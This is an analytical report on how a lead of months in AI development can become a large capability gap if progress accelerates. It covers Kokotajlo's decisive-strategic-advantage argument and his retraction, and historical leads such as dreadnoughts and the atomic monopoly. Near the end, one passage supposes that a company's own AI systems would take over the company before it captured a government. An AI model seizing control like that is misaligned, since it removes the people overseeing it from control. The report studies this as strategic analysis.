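# How a Lead of Months Becomes a Capability Gap When AI Progress Accelerates

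## What it means to be six months ahead

Companies and governments that build advanced artificial intelligence usually describe a lead in units of time. One developer is six months ahead of another, or one country trails another by a year. The same six-month lead can mean a small or a large gap in capability, depending on how much AI improves in that time. Many researchers expect progress to speed up as AI systems take over the research that produces their successors, a process they call recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, lists among the dangers of this process a wider capability gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, and with it a greater chance that the winner takes all.

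The most extreme worry is that a lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Whether a lead of a few months could grow that large depends on how sharply progress accelerates and how fast the leader's advances reach its rivals. This spread, usually called diffusion, happens through publication, staff moves, copying and theft.

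In this report, the leader is the party with the most capable AI, and the follower is the rival behind it. Either may be a company, a state, or an AI system with its own goals. The same arithmetic applies to leads between any of them, though they differ a good deal in how they could learn from each other.

### Lag, catch-up time and gap

In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated so far. The tests covered cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. By then OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which scored 1260 points on CAISI's capability scale, compared with 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every 200 points triple the odds that a model solves a given task, so a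 460-point lead makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The eight months are the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The 460 points, or the factor of 12.5, are the capability gap, which is the difference or ratio between their capabilities at the same moment, on a stated scale. Neither figure gives the catch-up time, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the lag the backward-looking gap and the catch-up time the forward-looking gap. People usually mean the backward-looking gap, since the forward-looking one requires forecasting the follower's computing power, talent and help from AI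 itself.

The calendar lag, the catch-up time and the capability gap are all distances on a plot of capability against time, with one line for each party. The calendar lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's position today back to the leader's line. The catch-up time is the horizontal distance from the leader's position today forward to the follower's line. The gap is the vertical distance between the two positions. For example, if the leader is at 60 points and gains two a month, while the follower is at 48 and gains one, the gap is 12 points. The leader was at 48 six months ago, so the lag is six months. The follower will need twelve months to reach 60.

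If the leader had instead stayed at 48 until a month ago and gained all twelve points since then, the lag would be only one month, but the gap and the follower's catch-up time would be the same. A short calendar lag is therefore weak evidence of a close race when the leader has just sped up.

The two times can differ in practice. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI fits statistically to many benchmarks. If the trend of Chinese models continued, they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its release and a little under eight months after Kimi-K3's announcement. The forecast is uncertain (the 90% band runs from late December 2026 to June 2027, and Mythos Preview's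 score is itself an estimate), but even the early end of the band implies a wait slightly longer than the measured lag.

### The same path, some months later

Suppose the follower retraces the leader's path exactly, L months later. Write A(t) for the leader's capability at time t. The follower's capability at that time is A(t − L), and the ratio between them is

A(t) / A(t − L),

which is the factor by which the leader has grown in the last L months. All the earlier progress cancels, because the follower has made it too. The difference, A(t) − A(t − L), is likewise whatever the leader has added in those months. On these terms the catch-up time equals the lag, and a lead of L months is worth what L months of progress are worth at the time.

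If a follower stays L months behind a leader and both gain the same amount of capability every month, the difference between them stays fixed and the ratio falls towards one. If capability instead doubles every d months, the ratio stays at 2^(L/d) and the difference also doubles every d months. With a six-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the follower is at 35 when the leader is at 100. A year later they are at 283 and 800, so the difference has grown from 65 to 517, while the leader is still 2.8 times as capable.

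The ratio grows only if the doubling time shortens. The table shows the result for a constant six-month lead.

| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Leader's capability divided by follower's | Follower's capability as a share of leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 0.75 | 1.7 | 59% |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 2 months | 3 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 | 1.6% |

Halving the doubling time squares the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. With a six-month lead, shortening the doubling time from eight months to four raises that ratio from about 1.7 to 2.8, while shortening it from two months to one raises it from 8 to 64.

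Each row assumes that the doubling time has held for the full six months. If progress sped up during that time, the ratio is lower than the latest doubling time implies. For example, three months of doubling every four months, followed by three months of doubling every two, give 2.25 doublings and a ratio of 4.8. The ratio reaches eight only after six months at the faster pace, so it never gets there if progress slows again sooner.

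Faster diffusion could cancel the effect of acceleration on the ratio. The ratio depends only on L/d, so it stays constant if the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. If the doubling time fell from four months to one, the lag would have to fall from six months to about six weeks to keep the ratio at 2.8.

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's widens when, and only when, the leader's percentage growth rate today exceeds its rate L months ago, where L is the lead in months. On a shared path, that earlier rate is also the follower's rate today. Acceleration in the everyday sense, where each month brings a larger gain than the last, is not enough. If capability grows as the square of time, a leader with a six-month lead is four times as capable as the follower twelve months in, but only 1.2 times as capable sixty months in, although the difference between them has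 grown more than sixfold.

### Why the lag would stay constant

The derivation assumes a constant lag, and there is a mathematical reason to expect one under rather strict conditions. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses growth laws of the form dA/dt = f(A), in which the speed of progress depends only on the capability already reached, not on the date. Two parties that follow the same law therefore progress at the same speed at each capability level, even if they reach it at different times, so the lag between them stays constant.

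If the leader reaches level 100 in January, 200 in April and 400 in May, a follower six months behind reaches 100 in July, 200 in October and 400 in November. The lag is six months at every milestone, however steep the growth curve is. But in May, the leader is at 400 and the follower has not reached 100.

How a lead changes depends on the source of the acceleration. Suppose both parties are growing at the same steady exponential rate, with the follower six months behind, and both double their pace on the same day because of an outside change, such as a better chip that both can buy. The follower will now reach the leader's present level in three months instead of six, but the ratio of their capabilities will stay the same. The lag stays constant while the ratio widens only if each party's acceleration comes from its own capability, at the moment it attains that capability. Real AI research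 probably has some of both kinds of acceleration. A leader that keeps its best research model in-house is close to the second case, while one that sells access to the model also speeds up the follower's research.

Saying that two parties obey the same law and learn nothing from each other assumes that they have equal resources, that nothing diffuses between them, and that they follow the same path.

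f implicitly includes resources. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written by a forecasting group to defend its scenario of the coming years, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI development and China about 15%. The gap between individual projects is smaller, because the American chips are split among many companies. The group expected a single Chinese national effort with 10% of the world's computing power to face a leading American company with 15 to 20%. If having less computing power makes a follower take longer than the leader at every stage, its lag grows with each one, even when progress isn't accelerating.

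Diffusion of knowledge between developers tends to narrow the gap. The AI Futures Project calls algorithmic secrets leaky because a rival can learn a lot about a model by talking to it, reading its developer's papers and documentation, or hiring the people who built it. The group thinks this leakage explains why no major American or Chinese developer trails the others by much more than a year. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, so the forces that widen and narrow the gap roughly balance. That balance is a forecast about chips and secrets and does not follow from the growth law.

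The assumption that models follow the same path is also doubtful, because a model can be further behind in some fields than in others. Kimi-K3 matched the best American model at writing efficient code for graphics chips, according to scaling01. But on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, so its lag there was more than seven months.

The argument depends heavily on these assumptions. In one exchange on an internet forum, a participant presented a graph in which the calendar lead stayed constant while technological progress shot upwards, so that the gap between the parties became enormous. The participant considered this one of the most elegant arguments that a decisive strategic advantage is likely. Someone replied that the graph was speculation, because its maker had simply assumed both the constant lead and the steep rise. They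 added that as AI improves, it also becomes better at stealing a rival's code, model weights and training data, and if attack outpaces defence, the leader's calendar lead will shrink. They then asked for a positive reason why the lead should stay constant in calendar time while the work done per month rises in both countries. The shared growth law is such a reason, but only for parties that do not learn from each other, and theft is a way of learning. The objection stands until someone shows that diffusion is slow compared with the doubling time.

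### The choice of scale

A ratio of 64 means little until we know what quantity it compares. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess as an example. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a measure of strength based on the odds of winning, so it is equally correct to say that the programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

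The same holds for general AI systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a statistical model to the scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, giving each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty on one common scale. The ECI uses the same method with different units. The frontier rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. They then compared C with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given rate of success, and found that

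time horizon ≈ exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The time horizon grows exponentially with C, so a steady rise of 0.55 units a year in C multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year, doubling it roughly every four months. A six-month lead is then a constant 0.28 units of C and a constant factor of 2.8 in time horizon. The conversion is approximate (the fit explains 85% of the variation in log time horizons), but it shows that a fixed difference on this kind of index can correspond to a fixed ratio in something more tangible. If growth in C accelerated, both the difference and the ratio would increase.

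Percentage differences on such an index are close to meaningless because its zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, and point out that adding any constant to all the capabilities and difficulties would fit the data equally well. GPT-5 scores 2.65, and a model six months behind it would score about 2.38, or 10% less. Adding 100 to every score would reduce the percentage difference between the same two models to less than 0.3%.

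Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, which compresses the gap between strong models. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 by 99% to 96% on one mathematics competition and by 71% to 32% on a set of hacking challenges. Those margins are three and 39 percentage points, but the leads are nearly the same when measured in odds of success. GPT-5.5's odds were about four times DeepSeek V4's in the mathematics competition and about five times in the hacking challenges.

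Headline figures comparing the United States and China need the same care, because a performance gap of a few percent is compatible with a lag of many months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3% in October 2026, the lowest on record. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from the AI safety research programme SPAR, had found a gap of 1.4% to 6.8% in March, depending on the metric.

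Unlike other measures of the gap, a lead measured in time is the same on any scale that ranks the models in the same order, because every such scale gives the same date on which the leader was as capable as the follower is now. Whether progress is accelerating does depend on the scale, because progress may show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another. Anyone who claims that the gap is widening therefore has to specify the quantity in which it widens, such as hours of human work, the odds of breaking into a network, or the output of a research laboratory. Equal steps on a benchmark index may not be equal steps in any of these.

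## Daniel Kokotajlo's argument of 2019 and his retraction

Long before anyone measured the leads between AI models in months, researchers disagreed about whether a short lead could become decisive. They argued mostly about takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff would widen the gap between the leader and everyone else, making a single dominant project more likely. The leading projects in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next, so a takeoff lasting weeks could be over before the runner-up's had begun. A longer takeoff could also leave one project dominant. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarised Bostrom's point that if takeoff accelerates, a second project may begin its takeoff before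 the first has finished and still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

### Christiano's case for many competitors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected takeoff to be gradual, by which he meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Growth would be far faster than today's, but many firms and countries would share in it, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the wider dispute, illustrates the idea with British GDP, a smooth exponential curve on which the Industrial Revolution hardly stands out.

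Christiano gave his reasons in a guest contribution to Grace's guide. A small group with better technology still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. It will usually sell or lease the technology, which is worth more when more people use it. In wartime a sale may help the enemy, but even then Christiano expected coalitions to form and share their technology, until at most a handful of factions were left. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, and even then it would produce only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

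Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, reconstructs why Christiano thought no single winner would emerge. The runners-up have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can fight back fairly effectively. They also soon reach the leader's current level, although the leader will have advanced by then. How much that last point matters depends on how far the leader advances in the meantime.

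### From 30 years to three, or to four months

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture and argued that a single project might come to dominate anyway. He had heard Christiano describe the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". In such a future, Kokotajlo put the chance at 30% or more that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to. (He later worked at OpenAI and is now executive director of the AI Futures Project, according to Lawfare.)

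Kokotajlo began with war, using Elo ratings from chess to compare armies that never fought each other. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He put the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above Poland, and also about 400 points above the entire world of 1910 if the whole country were transported back in time. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. The ratings are guesses, and Kokotajlo said he was no historian, but he needed only the rough conclusion that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered them.

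If progress runs ten times faster than in the industrial era, three years bring as much of it as 30 years did then. If it runs 100 times faster, 0.3 years (a little under four months) are enough. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years should therefore be decisive in the future Christiano described. Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were fairly common among technology projects, and that about a year was normal for some of the best-funded ones.

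People often objected that a project could only get so far ahead by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model. Each project makes discoveries at some rate and decides whether to publish or hoard them. It can use everything anyone has published, plus its own hoard. Suppose other people publish 900 ideas a year, while the leader hoards 100 of its own and its nearest rival hoards 80. The leader has made only about a tenth of the year's discoveries, but it gains access to 1,000 ideas and its rival gains access to 980, so the gap widens by 20 ideas. If access to more ideas also makes a project discover more, the gap widens faster.

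Hoarding works only if the project can keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only a bit more common while research became 10 to 100 times faster, because both would still depend on people in the same kinds of institutions. He wasn't particularly confident about this. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. England had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but an entire economy leaks far more than a single project, and the spies had decades to work. He also didn't expect the pressure to earn money to rise in proportion to the speed of research. DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

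Rivals might pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because he believed AI progress depends heavily on rare, talented people talking to each other in person. If a coalition succeeded, it would in effect be another single project with a decisive lead.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing early in the takeoff. The front-runner starts a year ahead of the next project, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months midway through. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives five to 50 years. His threshold for a decisive lead was 30 years, so a six-month lead is decisive only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era.

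### Ideas and years

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for DSA and that such leads are common, though he hadn't looked into either claim in detail. But he gave up the claim that a project had a good chance of keeping such a lead through several years of takeoff.

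Kokotajlo had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One counts the ideas the leader has that its rival lacks, and the other is the time the rival needs to catch up. When ideas arrive faster, the rival can close the same gap in ideas in less time. If the leader has hoarded 300 ideas and the rival gains 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the rival then starts to gain 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader about four months ahead.

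| Ideas the follower gains each year | Catch-up time for 300 hoarded ideas | Hoard needed for a three-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 years | 300 |
| 1,000 | about 4 months | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 days | 30,000 |

When the pace rises, the catch-up time shrinks immediately, but the calendar lag takes longer to fall. If the leader is 300 ideas ahead and both parties go from 100 ideas a year to 1,000 on the same day, the lag that day is still three years, because the leader had the follower's current stock of ideas three years earlier. The lag then falls to about four months over the next four months. Judging by the lag, the follower would seem to be catching up rapidly during that time, although the leader would still be 300 ideas ahead.

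Kokotajlo's mistake doesn't affect the case of projects that hoard everything, because their lead in time stays constant, as it does under a shared growth law. He compared these projects to two identical cars accelerating one after the other on a highway ramp. The distance between the cars grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead on the highway.

Real projects learn a great deal from published work. Kokotajlo considered a leader that produces 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public sources. This is like a race in which most of the leading car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. A 15-metre gap is a three-second lead at 5 metres per second, but only a half-second lead at 30. The leader may gain a few metres as both cars speed up and still lose most of its lead measured in seconds.

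The wind stands for progress that helps both parties, such as a better chip that either can buy. Kokotajlo concluded that a leader responsible for a small fraction of general progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead throughout a takeoff as to extend a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

One reader thought the post deserved a place in a collection of the best writing of 2019 anyway, because a gradual takeoff could still lead to a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that this was possible, but he thought his corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". The more widely progress is distributed, the less likely a single winner becomes.

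### If ideas decide the contest

Another reader of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe". He called his model "a bit janky" because it makes the outcome depend on time and then lets the time required shrink as progress speeds up.

Kokotajlo's threshold shrinks in years but stays fixed when measured in ideas. Suppose the industrial era produced 100 ideas a year, so a 30-year lead equaled 3,000 ideas. Three years at 1,000 ideas a year also produce 3,000, as do 0.3 years at 10,000. A leader that enters the takeoff three years ahead at the old pace has a lead of only 300 ideas, a tenth of what it needs. The argument of 2019 therefore still fails in these units, because the leader has to build most of its decisive lead during the takeoff itself.

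If nothing leaks and a decisive lead is a fixed number of ideas, faster progress can bring that lead sooner, provided that it continues for long enough. Suppose Kokotajlo's leader, which makes 10% of its new ideas itself, faces a follower that does no research and uses only public ideas. At 1,000 ideas a year, the leader adds 100 to its hoard annually and needs 27 years to get from 300 to 3,000. At 10,000 a year, it needs 2.7 years. If it makes 30% of its new ideas itself, it needs nine years at the slower rate and about eleven months at the faster one.

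The answer is different if the ratio between the two stocks of ideas is what matters. If the leader makes 10% of its new ideas in-house, the follower has the other 90%. Once the ideas of the takeoff far outnumber everything known before it, the leader has 100 ideas for every 90 of the follower's, a ratio of 1.11. Faster progress cannot push the ratio above that limit. The limit is 1.43 if the leader makes 30% of its new ideas in-house, and 2 if it makes half of them.

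Acceleration doesn't widen the ratio indefinitely when the leader and follower draw most of their ideas from the same pool. The share of progress that the leader makes and keeps to itself sets the limit. Kokotajlo had no data on whether an army, for example, needs a fixed number of better techniques to defeat another or a fixed multiple. He suggested testing whether ideas determine dominance by checking whether the number of years of lead needed for it has fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year.

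The toy model also counts all ideas as equally useful, so it can't represent a project that is slightly ahead overall but far ahead in one field. Another comment on the review distinguished a broad advantage, across many capabilities, from a tall one, which is an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability. The commenter expected new fields to begin with a burst of easy discoveries, so that different projects pull ahead in different fields. A leader with only 10% more ideas overall could then be far ahead in one field that matters in war, such as breaking into computer networks.

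### Secrets that leak at human speed

Kokotajlo's retraction weakens his claim about leaks less than his claim about holding a lead. A commenter on the review suggested that technology might speed up abruptly while the social side of spying and leaking did not, which would make hoarding easier than in earlier periods of acceleration. Kokotajlo replied that he had been thinking of something like this in 2019. He now thought it would be a factor, but he couldn't tell whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

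The toy model gives an idea of its size. Suppose again that the leader makes 10% of its new ideas itself and the follower does no research, but that every secret now leaks after three years. At a steady 1,000 ideas a year, the leader always has 300 secrets. The follower also gains 1,000 ideas a year, including the leaked ones, so it is about four months behind. At a steady 10,000 a year the leader has 3,000 secrets, and the follower is still about four months behind. The catch-up time is simply

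share of the leader's new ideas made in-house × time they stay secret,

and the pace of progress drops out. If secrets instead leaked ten times sooner at the faster pace, the hoard would stay at 300 and the lead would be 11 days.

A constant four-month lead at 100 times the industrial pace is about the shortest that Kokotajlo had thought decisive, but it takes time to build. If the pace jumps from 1,000 ideas a year to 10,000, the leader has about 1,200 secrets after one year, a lead of seven weeks, and reaches 3,000 only after three years. A one-year takeoff is too short for slow leaks to help this leader much, because the leader produces so few of the new ideas. If it produced 30% of them and still kept each secret for three years, its steady lead would be about eleven months.

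The subject came up again in the discussion of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), in which the researcher Tom Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. Davidson thought that stopping technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. Kokotajlo disagreed. He argued that if China were making progress at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart, understand and copy a new Chinese product. He also expected spying to decline, because AI systems in a data centre would replace the people who know the secrets.

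Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since copiers start with extra clues. Kokotajlo granted the point for two countries with similar AI. But he argued that a follower six months behind at that pace might have AI that was still worse than the best human researchers, as in his group's scenario *AI 2027*. Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow for the follower to catch up, but added that the follower might be able to buy access to the leader's AI.

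Their exchange reveals that the toy model assumes public ideas reach everyone at once and leaks take a fixed time. If a follower needs capable AI to use what it copies, diffusion slows as the capability gap widens. A small lead could then become self-sustaining once it grew past some point, and the 90% of progress that is nominally public would no longer help the leader and the follower equally. But if the leader sells access to its best models, the follower can use those models to copy.

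### Companies and states

Christiano's main objection in 2019 was that a company earns money for research by letting others use its technology, so one that keeps everything to itself falls behind in computing power and then in technology. Kokotajlo pointed to investors and rich parent companies that fund loss-making projects for years. But he came to accept that in an economy growing as fast as the one under discussion, a funder who can afford the leading project one year may be poor compared with the next year's funders.

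A company can get around this by selling the use of its technology while keeping the technology itself secret, as Google does with its search algorithms. Kokotajlo himself suggested that a government could tax an economy growing rapidly on public ideas and spend the revenue on a project that keeps its own ideas secret, so the project's budget would grow along with everyone else's.

Christiano was less sceptical about states than about companies. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes a comment in which he agreed that a major world power might pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen over shorter timescales as progress accelerated. States differ from companies in their starting size. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 years comes from great powers that already controlled a good part of the world's resources. A commenter on the 2019 post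 noted that a project spending a billion dollars a year is about one part in 100,000 of the world economy. Such a project would have to double in size about 17 times to match the world economy, while a country with an eighth of world output would have to double three times.

Kokotajlo was surprised by how much Christiano had conceded, and wondered whether they had been talking past each other. He imagined a company using advanced technology to take over the American government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, rather than fighting a war against the United States. The company's own AI systems would probably have taken over the company first. A small group can take over a large state in this way without having to outgrow it.

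He had other doubts about his retraction. Under the corrected model, sudden shifts in power should be rare when progress is widely shared, but he thought history was full of them and was confused by the mismatch. He also thought research might be less widely shared than in the model. Doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would, he thought, probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive strategic advantage. He still thought such an advantage was probably more likely with AI than in earlier technological revolutions. By then he was thinking less about who could conquer the world and more about points of no return, which might come before anyone could conquer it.

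## How large a gap has to be to decide a contest

Kokotajlo's 30-year threshold came from imagined wars between armies of different decades. Three historical leads provide firmer evidence. Britain led the world in industrial machinery from the late eighteenth century and led Germany in modern battleships after 1906, and the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The leaders had better technology than their rivals, but often had very little of it in use.

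### Britain's machines

Richard Arkwright patented his cotton-spinning machine in 1769. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, emigrated to the United States, rebuilt the machine from memory and had it running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. The lag in that technology was about 21 years, but the gap in output lasted much longer. Around 1860, Britain had about 2% of the world's population and still made about half of the world's iron.

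Parliament tried to stop the machines from being exported. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official journal, lists four statutes passed between 1774 and 1786. They banned loading machines, tools, models or plans used in the cotton, steel or iron industries onto ships bound for foreign ports. Half of any forfeit went to the Crown and half to whoever brought the case. Other laws barred skilled workers from leaving the country.

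Foreign governments recruited British workmen despite the bans. John Holker, a Jacobite born near Manchester, spent several decades obtaining English tools and samples for the French government and enticing experienced workmen to France, according to *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history from the European industrial heritage network ERIH. The bans also divided British industry. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter published in 1832, Babbage complained that they sacrificed the makers of machinery to the manufacturers who used it. Jeremy (1977) studied the Board of Trade's records in *Damming the Flood* and found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. Parliament repealed much of it in 1824 and 1825 and dropped the last controls on machinery in 1843.

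Britain's industrial lead helped it defeat states that had not begun to industrialise, such as China in the war of 1839 to 1842. It gave Britain no such power over France or the United States, whose engineers could use the technology they obtained. A two-decade lead in a machine brought great commercial advantage, but Britain could not stop capable followers from industrialising.

### Dreadnought and the German reply

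HMS Dreadnought could fire eight heavy guns to one side, twice as many as other battleships of its day. Portsmouth dockyard began building it in October 1905 and finished in December 1906. Ross notes in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that a large warship normally took two years and that British yards could not sustain the faster pace. The builders saved time by using guns and turrets already completed for other ships, as John Abbatiello explains in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

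An Italian engineer had publicised the idea in 1903, and the American and Japanese navies had similar plans. Japan began building the Satsuma in 1905 to a design with twelve 12-inch guns, but fitted only four because it was short of barrels, according to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*.

Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, puts Britain's lead over Germany in developing dreadnoughts at one year, but his list of ships shows a longer gap between the first finished ships. Germany finished its first dreadnought, the Nassau, in October 1909, 34 months after Britain's. Britain had only one dreadnought for the first 15 of those months, but by October 1909 it had eight, including battlecruisers, which gave up armour for speed. At the end of 1907 Germany had about 25 older battleships built or under construction, and judged by heavy guns alone, one Dreadnought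 was equal to two of them.

The new ship also made Britain's own older battleships obsolete, and Britain had far more of them than Germany did. Critics accused Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed the design through, of throwing that advantage away. Germany now had to match a handful of new ships instead of a fleet Britain had built over decades.

| Date | British dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, built or building | German | Ratio |
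|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1907 | 9 | 4 | 2.3 |
| End of 1908 | 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Spring 1911 | 27 | 17 | 1.6 |
| Outbreak of war, 1914 | 45 | 26 | 1.7 |

The first three rows come from Sondhaus and the last from Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), in the same encyclopedia, 1914-1918-online. Germany almost drew level in 1908 because it had raised its programme to four ships a year, while the British government, which had social reforms to pay for, had cut its own to two. Britain then ordered eight ships for 1909, and Australia and New Zealand funded two more. British ministers feared that Germany might have 17 or even 21 of the new ships by 1912, but it had nine at the start of that year and 14 at the end.

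Britain could raise taxes to pay for the ships, though doing so took a constitutional crisis. Germany found it much harder to raise new revenue. Bönker judges that Britain had won the race almost as soon as the race began. The early design had given Britain a lead of a few ships, but it stayed ahead because of its money and shipyards.

Naval strategists of the time believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance in battle. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the German fleet, aimed for that proportion. By the end of 1909 he was willing to accept 15 British ships for every 10 German, while the British Admiralty wanted 16. Britain ended up with a larger advantage than that, and according to Sondhaus its numbers made Germany reluctant to use its fleet. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, with 37 British dreadnoughts and battlecruisers against 21 German, neither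 destroyed the other. Britain's lead gave it control of the sea but could not decide a war fought mainly on land.

### Four years with the only bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies in the Manhattan Project, tested one 49 months later, in August 1949. Until then, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city, but its stockpile was at first tiny.

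| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |

The US Department of Energy (1993) released the American figures after the Cold War. The Soviet figures are estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from an Indian disarmament group. Some tables still use older, higher American estimates, such as the 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949 in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

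Even the official figures overstate how ready the bombs were. In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had parts for seven bombs and had assembled none. The B-29, the first aircraft to deliver them, carried one at a time (Norris, 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). A dozen bombs could not have destroyed the Soviet army, although two had helped to end the war with Japan, which by then had lost most of its fleet.

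American leaders tried to use their atomic monopoly to reach a settlement. In June 1946 they proposed putting all atomic resources, including their own bombs, under an international authority. The talks stalled because the Soviet Union objected to verification.

The United States kept a large numerical advantage after 1949, with about 60 warheads for each Soviet one in 1950. Norris argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance, and that the United States could neither sustain its superiority nor exploit it. This is limited evidence about how large a gap has to be to decide a contest, because the United States never tried to disarm the Soviet Union by force. Nobody knows whether 170 bombs would have been enough to do so in 1949.

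### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he put at 20 to 30 years of military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and at least matched the coalition in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed this to better equipment, such as guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

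He expects AI researchers, perhaps billions of them, to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He also thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI went from roughly human level to well beyond it in that time. Using Kokotajlo's arithmetic, matching the coalition's lead would require being two to three years ahead at ten times the normal pace of progress, one year ahead at 20 to 30 times, or four months ahead at 60 to 90 times.

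But Iraq faced weapons that the coalition had already built in quantity and trained crews to use. Aschenbrenner's lead is in AI, which would still have to design weapons that someone would then have to build. Britain had only one modern battleship for the first 15 months of its lead, and the United States had only 13 atomic bombs in the second year after Hiroshima.

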